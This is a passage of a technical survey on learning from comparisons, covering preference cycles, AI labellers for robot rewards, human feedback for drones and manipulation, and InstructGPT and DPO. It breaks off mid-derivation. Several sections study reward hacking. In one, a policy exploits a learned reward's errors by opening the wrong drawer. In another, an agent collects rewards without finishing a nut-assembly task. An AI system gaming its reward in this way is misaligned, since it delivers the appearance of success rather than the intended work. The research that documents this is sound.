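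Election data suggest that cycles are rare among small numbers of options. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025), Barbaro and Kurella examined 253 electoral polls from 59 countries and found no robust evidence of a majority cycle in any of them. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a wider range of rankings, including sports results, and treats each collection of rankings of the same options as an election. One option beat every other in 86% of these elections, and in another 8% an option lost to none but tied with at least one. Rankings of cities were the main exception, where these shares were 37% and 28%. In the remaining 35%, every city lost to some other city, which is possible only if there is a cycle.

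Evidence about language models comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Xing found a cyclic pattern in these votes that was too large to be sampling noise. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million votes and also found that Bradley–Terry scores were slightly wrong, especially for closely related models. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 model in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied a win rate of 60.3%. But statistical models that allow cycles predicted new votes hardly any better than Bradley–Terry. The votes compare language models across many prompts, so they do not show how often cycles occur among answers to the same prompt.

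AI judges produce cycles more often. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three judges on sets of three long answers and found cycles in 4.7% of sets for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four AI judges compared eight summaries of each document. Between 33% and 50% of documents had at least one three-way cycle, but eight summaries form 56 sets of three, and few of these sets were cycles.

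Some of these cycles are probably mistakes. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) links them to the order in which the judge sees the answers. Asking the judge in both orders and averaging the results would reduce this error, while computing a minimax winner would treat the error as a real preference. Cycles that come from pooling may also have a simpler remedy. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) fits several consistent rankings, instead of one, to a language model's choices. Fitting several rankings could also let a system serve each group of people according to its own ranking.

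None of these studies covers comparisons of robot behaviour, so the case for SPO in continuous control rests on cycles that researchers built into scripted labellers.

### The cost in comparisons

SPO compares each new trajectory with the whole queue, so a queue of 100 requires 100 answers per trajectory. On the tasks with a true reward, SPO used about a million comparisons, while the reward-model method used 2.5 million. Swamy and colleagues did not try to reduce the number for either method. At three to five seconds per answer, a million comparisons would take a person between 830 and 1,390 hours. PEBBLE needed only 1,400 comparisons on its walking tasks, because its reward model could score new behaviour without further comparisons.

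SPO could instead get its preference labels from a model fitted to a fixed set of human comparisons. Swamy and colleagues describe this version but do not test it. The policy might exploit errors in the preference model, as policies do with reward models.

Applying the method to language models takes additional computation. Answers to different prompts are not comparable, so a shared queue does not work and the model has to write at least two answers to every prompt. Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 evaluations, while a reward model can score them with eight.

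## Comparisons made by AI models: RL-VLM-F

Self-play preference optimization and PEBBLE's hardest robot-arm tasks needed more comparisons than most people would be willing to make. Developers of language models had already used AI models to judge written answers. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to robots by replacing the person making the comparisons with a vision-language model, a large pretrained network that takes images and text and writes text. The user supplies only a short description of the goal, such as "to open the drawer".

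### From two images to a reward

RL-VLM-F builds on PEBBLE and repeats four steps:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and the algorithm stores camera images of the results.
2. The algorithm picks pairs of stored images at random and sends them to the vision-language model with the goal description.
3. The model describes each image and any difference between them in terms of the goal. A second prompt repeats this description and asks for a label: 0 if the first image is closer to the goal, 1 if the second is, and −1 if the description is unsure or finds no difference.
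4. The algorithm discards the pairs labelled −1, fits the reward model to the rest, and then updates the stored rewards and the policy as PEBBLE does.

On the robot-arm tasks, the algorithm asked about 40 pairs every 4,000 steps, up to a limit of 20,000.

Each segment is a single image, which can show how far a drawer is open but not how fast or how hard the robot is pulling. Wang and colleagues therefore intended the method for tasks where success is visible in a single image.

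### Results in 2024

Wang and colleagues tested RL-VLM-F on seven simulated tasks: balancing a pole, opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal, sweeping a cube into a hole, folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water. Google's Gemini Pro labelled the pairs for every task except cloth folding, for which they used OpenAI's GPT-4V because it did better.

RL-VLM-F beat every method that used the same information. One of these methods had the vision-language model score single images from 0 to 1. On the drawer task, most scores were probably 0, so the reward model learned to predict 0 everywhere. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) also found that AI comparisons agree with human judgement better than AI scores do.

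RL-VLM-F matched or beat learning from comparisons based on the true reward on every task except folding cloth. It did better on sweeping, probably because the hand-written reward for that task also rewards grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

The conditions on the robot-arm tasks were favourable because the researchers made the robot invisible in the images, placed the gripper near the object and centred the camera on it. In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) later ran RL-VLM-F with a newer open model on six robot-arm tasks. The success rate averaged 65% and ranged from 18% for pressing a button to 99% for closing a drawer. It was 34% for opening a drawer.

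Wang and colleagues also checked the labels against the true reward. Correct labels outnumbered wrong ones on every task, and accuracy was generally higher when the two images differed more in progress. Asking for the label in a single prompt, without a separate description stage, lowered success on three of four tasks.

### How accurate newer models are

Accuracy measurements from 2026 range from barely better than guessing to above 90%. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used a version of the RL-VLM-F prompt with GPT-5-mini to compare the final images of runs on six real robot set-ups. The labels were correct for 55.5% of pairs that differed in quality and for 65.1% of pairs in which one robot was doing a different task. Some errors may be abstentions (answers of −1), which cannot match the true order.

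Liang and colleagues' own model, Robometer, got 82.5% and 97.6% of these pairs right. It compares whole videos, and they trained it on more than a million recorded runs. They made the training comparisons without extra human labelling, by ranking successful runs above failed ones, runs of the requested task above runs of another task, and normal recordings above copies played partly backwards.

*R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) got good results from eight open models without such training. Each model described two videos separately, then chose between the descriptions. On average, the models agreed with the majority of three human judges on 82.9% of pairs from a standard simulated benchmark and on 91.9% from a simulation matched to a real robot. The policies in the second set had real success rates between 2% and 66%, so many of those comparisons were probably easy.

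Wu and colleagues measured the effect of difficulty by showing five models pairs of images from a demonstration of each task and asking which image showed more progress. The table gives averages by the number of frames between the two images.

| Frames apart | No answer | Correct when answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 76% | 62% |
| 6–10 | 71% | 85% |
| 11–20 | 67% | 97% |
| 21–30 | 48% | 99% |
| 31 or more | 28% | 99.7% |

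These demonstrations do not contain the strange failures of a half-trained policy, so accuracy during training may be lower.

Early in training, most images look alike. When Wu and colleagues ran RL-VLM-F on the drawer-opening task, the vision-language model gave no answer for 55% of the pairs. Their method, SPEAR, trains a small network to predict whether the model will answer, and multiplies that probability by the expected information from the answer. SPEAR needed 960 questions to reach 30% success, compared with 1,640 for RL-VLM-F. Each question took about 30 seconds of computing, several times longer than a person needs, but nobody had to be present. The full method, which also starts with a rough reward function written by the vision-language model, averaged 89% success on the six tasks.

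### Order, depth and force

The order of the images can affect a model's answer more than their content does. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) tested two small models on seven simulated tasks, with 10,000 comparisons per task. Accuracy ranged from 48% to 75%, while always choosing the same position would give 49.5%. On a window-opening task, one model chose the second image 94% of the time. The second image was better in only about half of the pairs, so a model with this bias can be right at most 56% of the time, and this one was right 55% of the time.

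A pure order bias does limited damage if the algorithm randomizes the order. Suppose a model automatically picks the second image in 80% of pairs and judges the other 20% correctly. Half of the automatic choices are correct by chance, so 60% of all labels are correct. The reward model then learns a difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, which is small but has the right sign. Describing the images separately before comparing them also helps. Wu and colleagues found that this largely removed the order bias they saw with the RL-VLM-F prompt, and in *R2S-Eval* 91.5% of choices stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the videos.

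Some errors come from information missing from the images. A flat image from one fixed camera may not show whether two objects are touching. In *RoboReward* (2026), Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a run that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel, not clearly placed on it. The style of a movement is also hard to judge. In *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion* (2026), the best model tested chose correctly in 74% of questions about how close a path should come to objects, but in only 64% of those about the path's style, even with the path drawn into the image.

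Images usually don't show how much force a robot applies. Wu and colleagues trained a real robot arm on three tasks with 500 to 720 AI comparisons each, and the arm sometimes pushed too hard, for example against an object's handle. They restricted its workspace and subtracted a small penalty from the reward whenever something blocked a commanded movement. This penalty is a hand-written reward term, which the comparisons were meant to make unnecessary.

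### Errors that a policy can exploit

Consistent errors do not cancel out the way the randomly reversed labels that researchers usually simulate do. If an AI model makes the same mistake whenever it judges a certain kind of behaviour, the reward model learns the mistake as part of the goal, and the policy may then produce more of that behaviour.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed this by training a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with Robometer as the reward. Success rose from 17% to 27%, but the share of runs in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead rose from 14% to 25%. Training on the simulator's own success signal raised success to 31% and wrong-drawer failures only to 16%. On a real arm, wrong-drawer failures made up 24% of trials after training with Robometer, 10% after training with the simulator's signal, and 8% before either.

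The usual accuracy test did not reveal the problem. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognize. But it scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalizes departures from the initial policy. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each run by

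exp(reward / β)

and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, where β is the strength of the penalty. The average rewards were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and about 0.18 for other failures. If every run earned its group's average and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% of runs, wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, and other failures would fall from 69% to 47%. With a strong penalty, a failure becomes more common whenever its reward is above the overall average, even if successes earn more.

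Developers can therefore check for such failures before training by labelling some runs of the initial policy and comparing the average rewards. Luo and colleagues also found a fix for training in simulation. They moved the objects not named in the instruction back to their starting positions, rendered the images again and scored those instead. Success then rose about as much as with the true signal, and wrong-drawer failures stayed at 16%.

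The share of correct labels thus does not reliably predict how well a policy will learn. Müller and Kudenko trained agents on RL-VLM-F's learned reward plus a true success signal. The learned reward helped with opening a window, where only 55% of labels were correct, but interfered with learning on a stove-burner task, where 70% were correct. They measured accuracy on images from expert runs, so the labels during training may have been more or less accurate.

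Their remedy uses the learned score Φ only as guidance. At each step from state s to state s′, it adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the true reward. Over a whole run these terms cancel, apart from a constant that depends on the starting state, so they do not change which policy is best, however wrong Φ is. Wrong labels can still slow learning. The guarantee also depends on a true success signal, which is unavailable in many of the tasks that comparisons are meant for. Without one, *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) found that an agent trained on a vision-language model's yes-or-no judgements collected high rewards on a nut-assembly task without ever completing it. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains the policy directly on AI comparisons, which avoids errors in a separate reward model but not errors in the labels.

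### Written rules for walking robots

Good walking depends on speeds, tilts and stumbles that are hard to see in still images. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, therefore gave a language model, GPT-5-mini, the recorded states of a simulated four-legged robot instead of pictures. The model compared pairs of trajectories under three sets of written rules:

- Velocity: the robot should stay close to the commanded speed, and no single bad moment should rule out a trajectory.
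- Stability: the body should stay near a given height, with little bouncing or tilting.
- Smoothness: actions should change little from step to step, but a trajectory without clear stumbles beats one with them, even if it is slightly less smooth.

The model judges each objective in a separate prompt, several times, and the majority answer becomes the label. A network with one output per objective learns three scores from these labels with the Bradley–Terry loss. The algorithm adds the scores with fixed weights to get a total σ(s) for each state, and rewards the robot for improving it:

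r = σ(current state) − σ(previous state)

If the total rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the reward is 0.5. If it then stays at 2.5, the reward is 0. The formula resembles Müller and Kudenko's, but here it is the whole reward, so wrong labels can change which policy is best. Using σ itself as the reward gave substantially worse results.

Separating the objectives made the labels more accurate. Chen and colleagues checked 100 pairs against a reward function written by an expert. A single overall judgement was right 63% of the time. With separate prompts and repeated questions, accuracy against the matching part of the expert's reward was 88% for velocity, 76% for stability and 98% for smoothness. These figures are not directly comparable with the 63%, because the separate questions are easier than the overall one. A single prompt covering all three objectives gave accuracies of 67%, 67% and 98%, and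 this comparison is better evidence for separate, repeated questions.

The researchers trained policies on flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles, using 500 labelled pairs for each reward model. On all four terrains, the robot followed speed commands about as well as one trained on the expert's reward, or better. It also did better than robots trained on a single overall AI judgement or on reward code written by a language model. The velocity and stability objectives alone did not teach the robot to walk, and all three objectives together performed nearly twice as well as the best pair.

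The expert's reward has ten terms, with weights ranging in size from 0.00000025 to 10. With written rules, the designer doesn't have to turn each idea into an equation, and the same wording worked on every terrain. But the designer still has to decide what matters and how much. Chen and colleagues set the three weights by hand, at 1.5, 1.0 and 0.1 on flat ground and hills, and raised the last to 0.25 for stairs and obstacles. Results varied little when the weights for velocity and stability were large, but got worse when the weight for smoothness was too large.

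The written rules can also be incomplete. The expert's reward penalizes high joint torques, leg collisions and movements beyond the joints' limits, but the rules mention none of these. A robot could therefore follow its speed commands closely while straining its motors, and the speed-tracking measure that Chen and colleagues used to compare the methods would not show the strain.

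## Human comparisons in drone flight and robot manipulation

Hand-written rewards and written rules can both leave out things that people notice when they watch a robot move. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 human comparisons to train a drone to perform one manoeuvre. A hand-written reward for the same manoeuvre agreed with the human on only 60.7% of pairs.

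### Teaching a drone to loop

The manoeuvre was a continuous powerloop, in which a four-rotor drone flies one vertical loop after another. The policy receives the drone's position, orientation and speeds, and outputs a total thrust and three rotation rates. The hand-written reward increases with speed around a target circle, up to a cap. It subtracts a penalty for drifting out of the circle's plane and a smaller one for jerky commands.

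The training method, REC (reward ensemble under confidence), begins with an exploration phase like PEBBLE's and trains the policy with PPO. It has an ensemble of five reward networks. Earlier systems used disagreement within the ensemble mainly to choose questions, but REC also uses it to predict the answers. At each step it takes the mean and the standard deviation of the five predicted rewards. The means add up to μ(A) over a clip A, and the squared standard deviations add up to σ(A)². The predicted preference is

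P(A over B) = Φ( [μ(A) − μ(B)] / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Suppose μ(A) is 1 higher than μ(B). The predicted preference for A is 92% if σ is 0.5 for both clips and 64% if σ is 2 for both. The Bradley–Terry model gives 73% in either case. An unexpected label therefore changes the networks less when their predictions for the clips already differ.

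The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent, so it probably understates the uncertainty. If a network's estimate is wrong at one moment of a loop, it is likely to be wrong at the next. With 60 steps and a standard deviation of 0.05 at each, independent errors give a σ of 0.39 for the clip, while perfectly correlated errors give 3.

To stop the networks from becoming alike, REC adds a loss term that keeps their average standard deviation near 0.05. Before each round of training, it resets the network that did worst on the newest labels. The policy also receives a random bonus that is larger where the networks disagree, so it tries behaviour they cannot yet score accurately.

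With 1,000 scripted comparisons based on the hand-written reward, REC reached 88.4% of the score of a policy trained directly on that reward. An earlier preference-based version of PPO reached 55.2%. These are averages of three runs that varied widely, because many agents never got beyond an initial half-flip. Adding the new preference formula to the earlier method raised its average score from 239 to 281. Adding the bonus as well lowered it to 154, and resetting a network raised it to 382. With so few runs, the results are weak evidence of which part of REC matters most.

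One person then replaced the scripted labeller. This annotator saw 1,064 pairs and skipped 64 of them, and training and labelling together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The annotator also chose which saved version of the policy to fly. The researchers loaded it onto a real 220-gram drone without further training, and it flew continuous powerloops. The three policies trained with the hand-written reward or with scripted labels did too, so the flights show that the policies work outside simulation but not which method is best. The drone also learned a vertical figure-eight from human comparisons alone, with the same training settings.

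### What 60.7% agreement implies

The annotator judged 76 of the 1,000 pairs to be ties. On the other 924, the annotator's choice matched the hand-written reward 561 times, and guessing would have matched it about half the time. A scripted labeller using this reward would therefore have contradicted the annotator on 39% of these pairs. The disagreement in the *MENTOR* experiments on pushing and navigation was 10% to 20%.

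Inexperience does not explain the gap, since the annotator had written the reward. Merk and colleagues argue that people judge a manoeuvre as a whole, by its smoothness, timing and visual impression, which are hard to express as a reward for single steps. People also see the shape of the path but not the rotation rates or energy use that the reward measures, and their judgement depends on the viewing angle.

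Some of the disagreement may be noise. The algorithm deliberately included pairs on which its reward networks disagreed, and many of these were probably closely matched. Showing the annotator the same pairs twice would help separate noise from a real difference in criteria. If the annotator was trying to apply the hand-written reward and made only random errors, the two sets of answers would match on 52% to 61% of pairs. A much higher match rate would mean the annotator was consistently applying other criteria.

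This figure means that a high score with scripted labellers is weak evidence that people will like the result, especially where style matters. REC's 88.4% measures how well it recovered the hand-written reward, and a method that recovered this reward perfectly could still produce loops that the annotator liked less. The drone experiment does not show whether people would like the result either, because no independent observers compared the finished flights. It also used one annotator and one manoeuvre, so it cannot show how much the reward and people's preferences differ for other annotators or tasks. The difference is probably smaller for tasks such as running fast, where the reward measures nearly everything people care about.

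### Comparing along several axes

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, describe two attempts at serving toast. In one, the robot picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In the other, it uses the spatula properly but drops the toast. People find it hard to say which attempt is better overall, and their answers are inconsistent. Freeform Preference Learning (FPL) lets them answer separately for hygiene and for the quality of the plating:

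1. A person watches two complete runs side by side, names the qualities that matter, such as speed or carefulness, and says which run is better on each. The algorithm drops ties.
2. A reward model receives the camera images and the name of one quality, and learns to score the run on that quality with the Bradley–Terry loss. It builds on a pretrained vision-language model, so it can treat "speed", "fast" and "efficient" as similar.
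3. The reward model scores every recorded run on a chosen list of qualities.
4. The policy learns to reproduce all the runs, good and bad, with each run's scores included in its instruction.
5. To use the policy, someone puts high scores in the instruction. The robot can then collect new runs for another round of comparisons.

The scores in the instruction are measured in standard deviations from the average of the recorded runs. If the average speed score is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, a run that scores 7 gets the label "speed: 1.5". The policy starts from a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that maps camera images and an instruction to robot actions.

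The researchers tested FPL on a real robot arm with four tasks: putting a cube into a requested bowl, folding shorts three times, moving toast to a plate, and setting a table with two plates, cutlery and a cup. Annotators chose which qualities to judge only in the toast task, where they used 41 different labels. In the other three, the researchers fixed the list beforehand, so most of the evidence is about judging qualities separately more than choosing them freely.

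People compared 239 to 325 pairs of runs per task. In the toast task, they gave 1,477 labels to 295 pairs, or about five each. Each label took a little over half as long as an overall comparison, because the time spent watching a pair was spread over several labels. A pair with five labels therefore takes about 2.7 times as long as a pair with one overall comparison.

The table gives success rates from about 20 trials per method. The two baselines with overall comparisons train and instruct the policy as FPL does, but with a single score. One uses as many pairs as FPL, and the other was meant to use as many labels, which required 800 to 1,625 pairs per task. Matching the number of labels would have taken too long for the shorts, so the researchers instead gave this baseline more labelling time than FPL.

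| Method | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Cloning with successful robot runs added | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall comparisons, same pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall comparisons, more pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| FPL | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

FPL's average is 38 percentage points above that of the next best method, cloning with successful runs added. Training on overall comparisons did no better than cloning on average, even with several times as many pairs. Since the policy training was the same, the separate judgements probably made the difference. The gap on individual tasks is less certain; on the shorts, for example, 55% and 30% correspond to 11 and 6 successes in 20 trials.

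Results were more mixed on the two simulated tasks. In the first, the robot had to put a loaf of bread and then a can into the correct boxes without dropping them. FPL succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% for overall comparisons, a difference within the margin of error. Using FPL's reward model to weight the recorded runs, instead of putting the scores in the instruction, succeeded only 18% of the time. On this task, how the policy used the scores mattered much more than having separate axes.

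The second simulated task tested whether the policy could combine qualities that never occurred together in the demonstrations. The robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but all the demonstrations for that peg were slow, and the fast ones all used the left-hand peg. FPL always succeeded and took 253 steps on average, while policies trained on overall comparisons took more than 390. When the researchers changed the scores in the instruction to request the left-hand peg, the same FPL policy again succeeded every time, in 242 steps. Policies with one overall score could also switch pegs, succeeding 96% and 97% of the time, but they remained slow.

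Someone still has to choose scores the policy can achieve, and the list of qualities is fixed after training. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) groups FPL with work on personalization, where several behaviours are valid and the robot must choose the one a particular user wants.

### Saying what should change

Hirota and colleagues criticized comparisons for conveying at most one bit each and replaced them with comments. The person watches one run and says how it should change, for example "move farther from the stove".

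The system first learns what such comments mean. It trains on pairs of runs, A and B, each pair with a sentence that describes how B differs from A but not which is better. One network turns each run into a list of numbers φ, and a language model turns the sentence into a list ψ of the same length. Training makes ψ point in the same direction as the difference between the runs, φ(B) − φ(A).

When a user comments on a run, the system adds ψ to φ to get the position of an imaginary run with the requested change. The reward model then learns, with the Bradley–Terry loss, that the imaginary run is better than the real one. It also learns that this change is better than the changes other comments would have produced, since the user could have made any of those comments instead. One comment therefore gives the reward model many comparisons, although the additional ones are guesses about what the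 user meant.

Ten people tested the method on a real robot arm that had to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan. Each person gave 20 comments and 20 comparisons, and half of them started with comments. In a survey, they rated comments 23.9% higher on average. Comments also took 11.3% less time to give, even though they had to be typed. Nine people found comments time-efficient, but only one said this of comparisons. More people were satisfied with the convenience of comparisons (eight) than with that of comments (six). In a separate study of ten people, choosing which runs to show by expected information raised survey ratings by another 8.3%, but its effect on ratings of the robot's behaviour was not statistically significant.

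The robot in these studies chose among 32 recorded runs instead of training a new policy, so errors in the learned reward had little chance to cause harm. The training sentences covered only speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon. A comment about an object missing from the training data would probably not work.

### Treating a takeover as a comparison

People who supervise a robot during training often take control when it is about to fail. Each takeover contains a comparison, because the person has rejected the robot's action and chosen another in the same state. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, store both actions and add the following term to the policy's loss:

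β(s) × [ distance from the policy's action to the human's − distance from the policy's action to the rejected one ]

A network sets the weight β(s) for each state. It learns from comparisons between the human's action and the action the policy would take now, and a value network provides these comparisons by predicting the return after each action. If the human's action has a value of 0.8 and the policy's has a value of 0.3, the target for β is the logistic function of the difference, 0.5, which is 0.62. If the policy has improved and the values are reversed, the target falls to 0.38. The robot also learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for completing the task, and starts with some successful demonstrations.

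The researchers trained a real robot arm on three tasks and then tested it without human help. The table compares OHP-RL with two methods that use human takeovers differently. HIL-SERL adds the human's actions to the robot's stored experience, and SILRI also trains the policy to imitate them.

| Task | HIL-SERL | SILRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Pushing a ball | 36% | 46% | 70% |
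| Moving a sandbag | 16% | 66% | 68% |

On the sandbag task, OHP-RL and SILRI performed almost equally well when the operator steered the arm back towards the right path. When the operator only moved it to a safe area, SILRI's success rate fell to 30% and OHP-RL's to 52%. Imitation trains the robot to copy a safe but unhelpful movement, while a comparison only trains it to prefer that movement to its own mistake. Learning from comparisons alone, without reinforcement learning from the task reward, reduced success on the bell task from 100% to 34%.

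In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) address the problem that when a person takes over a failing run and it ends in success, the value network also credits the mistakes that made the takeover necessary. Their method, PACT, uses a small network trained on 20 demonstrations to find moments before the takeover when the robot seemed to move backwards in the task. If the value network rates the robot's action above the human's at the takeover, PACT lowers the values it learns for the preceding mistakes. If the gap between the two ratings is 0.2, it subtracts 0.2 at the end of the faulty stretch, 0.04 in the middle and 0.01 at the start. A second term moves the policy towards the human's action and away from the robot's rejected action.

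On five tasks with a real arm, PACT had an average success rate of 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL. It also reduced the share of steps under human control from 47.1% to 32.3% and average training time from 81 to 63 minutes. The largest gain was on moving a part from one peg to another, where success rose from 10% to 62.5%. In a block-insertion test, success after 30 minutes was 90% with the full method, 80% without the policy term, and 60% without the value correction.

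HIL-SERL overestimated the value of the faulty stretches on all five tasks. PACT underestimated it on all five, and its error was larger than HIL-SERL's on four, so its values are not more accurate overall. Underestimating the value of mistakes may do less harm than overestimating it, since it discourages the policy from repeating them.

### What one comparison leaves open

Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2026), in *From Action Labels to Sets*, object that a comparison between two actions gives almost no information about the rest of a continuous range. Suppose an action is a number between −1 and 1, the robot proposes 0.6, and the operator chooses 0.2. A policy fits this comparison if it makes 0.2 slightly more likely than 0.6, even if most of its actions are near −0.9. The same problem arose in contrastive preference learning, where a policy could fit every comparison while favouring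 an action that nobody had judged. On many robot arms, an action consists of six or seven numbers, so the range of unjudged actions is far larger.

The losses used with takeovers do not fully avoid this. In the example, OHP-RL's term has the same value, −0.4, for every action from the operator's 0.2 down to −1. PACT's term is lowest at about −0.5, well past the operator's action, because it also rewards distance from the rejected action. Both methods therefore need the task reward to determine how far the robot should move, which is consistent with OHP-RL's poor result without that reward.

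Li and colleagues propose learning a set of acceptable actions from each correction. If the operator shows approximately the right action, the set can contain every action that lies within a chosen fraction of the distance between the robot's action and the operator's, measured from the operator's. With a fraction of one half, the example gives a set from 0.0 to 0.4. If the robot later proposes 0.0 in the same state and the operator again chooses 0.2, the second set runs from 0.1 to 0.3, and only actions in both sets remain acceptable. If the operator indicates only a direction, the set is a cone that opens in that direction. Training moves the policy's probability into these sets, starting from its current behaviour. In theory, repeated corrections narrow the choice to the best actions, provided that every set contains at least one of them.

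The researchers compared this method, CLIC, with a pairwise method in simulation, using accurate corrections from a scripted teacher. Both used a policy that can represent almost any distribution over actions. The pairwise method succeeded 44% of the time at pushing an object into place and never on the other three tasks. CLIC's success rate averaged 95% with cones and 97% with sets around the corrected action.

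Learning from sets also worked better than imitation when corrections were inaccurate. When the researchers added random noise to the corrections, a diffusion policy, which imitates the corrected actions exactly, fell from 96% to 34%, while both versions of CLIC stayed above 90%. But the type of set has to match the correction. When the teacher gave only small nudges in the right direction, cones achieved 93%, but sets around the nudged action achieved 0% because they excluded the best action.

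The objection is weaker for simple policies. If a policy's action probabilities always form a bell curve of fixed width, making one action more likely than another shifts the whole curve, so little probability can remain far away. Li and colleagues found that such policies learned reasonably well from corrections. The problem mainly affects flexible policies, which robot arms often need because a task can have several good solutions.

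Trained with human corrections on a real arm, CLIC solved eight of the ten hardest cases of a task that involved pushing one object into another, while a diffusion policy solved three. The arm also learned to catch a swinging ball, which was too fast for the operator to demonstrate. The operator instead nudged either the arm or the gripper. After training, the robot caught the ball on the first attempt 40% of the time and always within two attempts.

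## Fine-tuning language models on comparisons: InstructGPT and DPO

A comparison between two robot actions leaves most other possible actions unjudged. This matters less for a language model, because training on a huge amount of text has already taught it which continuations are plausible, so comparisons are mostly needed for choosing between sensible answers. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the policy. The state is the user's prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word).

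*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) fitted a reward model to people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then used PPO to train the summarizer on that reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same steps to a wide range of requests and called the result InstructGPT.

### How InstructGPT learned from rankings

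Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, started with GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict the next token. They hired about 40 contractors to provide the human judgements, and trained the model in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them by behavioural cloning, which language model researchers call supervised fine-tuning. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
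2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers written by the models. A reward model learned from the rankings with the Bradley–Terry loss.
3. PPO trained the language model on about 31,000 prompts, with the reward model scoring each finished answer. This step needed no human labels.

Developers can repeat the last two steps with answers from the improved model, but most of the comparisons for InstructGPT came from models trained only on demonstrations.

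A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. The 33,000 prompts therefore produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. As with the segment pairs in T-REX, these contain less information than the same number of independent pairs would. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, because each answer appeared in up to eight pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses.

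The reward model had 6 billion parameters, while the largest language model it trained had 175 billion. It can be wrong about answers unlike those in the comparisons, so step 3 subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the model produced by step 1:

reward = r(x, y) − β ln[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. π is the model being trained, and π_ref is the starting model. If training makes an answer 20 times as likely, the logarithm is about 3, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.3. The average of this logarithm over answers generated by π is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π has drifted from π_ref.

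Step 3 also made the model worse on some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation from French. Increasing β lowered the reward and never fully restored the lost skills. Mixing in training on GPT-3's pretraining text worked better, and the final InstructGPT models were trained this way.

### What the comparisons added

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time on prompts from customers who had contributed no training data, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. InstructGPT was trained on both demonstrations and rankings, so these figures include the benefit of the demonstrations. Against a model trained on the demonstrations alone, it won about 73% of the time, which better measures what the rankings added.

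Contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. For the InstructGPT model with 175 billion parameters, steps 1 and 3 together took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3 originally.

Contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of pairs. The reward model predicted their choices with 72% accuracy, and those of contractors whose rankings it had not trained on with 70%. A separate group who had provided no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as the contractors who had. InstructGPT had therefore not just learned the quirks of one small group, although both groups came from the same suppliers.

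When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that the result could not be predicted accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this caution came partly from the labelling instructions, which told contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty.

### Deriving direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced the reward model and PPO with a single loss. Their method, DPO, has a multi-step relative in contrastive preference learning. For one prompt, the derivation starts from the same objective as step 3 of InstructGPT, without the added text training:

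maximize over π:  E_π[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π, π_ref)

The best policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where the normalizer Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. This is the same reweighting that explained the robot arm's wrong-drawer failures. Substituting it into the objective shows why it is optimal, because the objective then becomes

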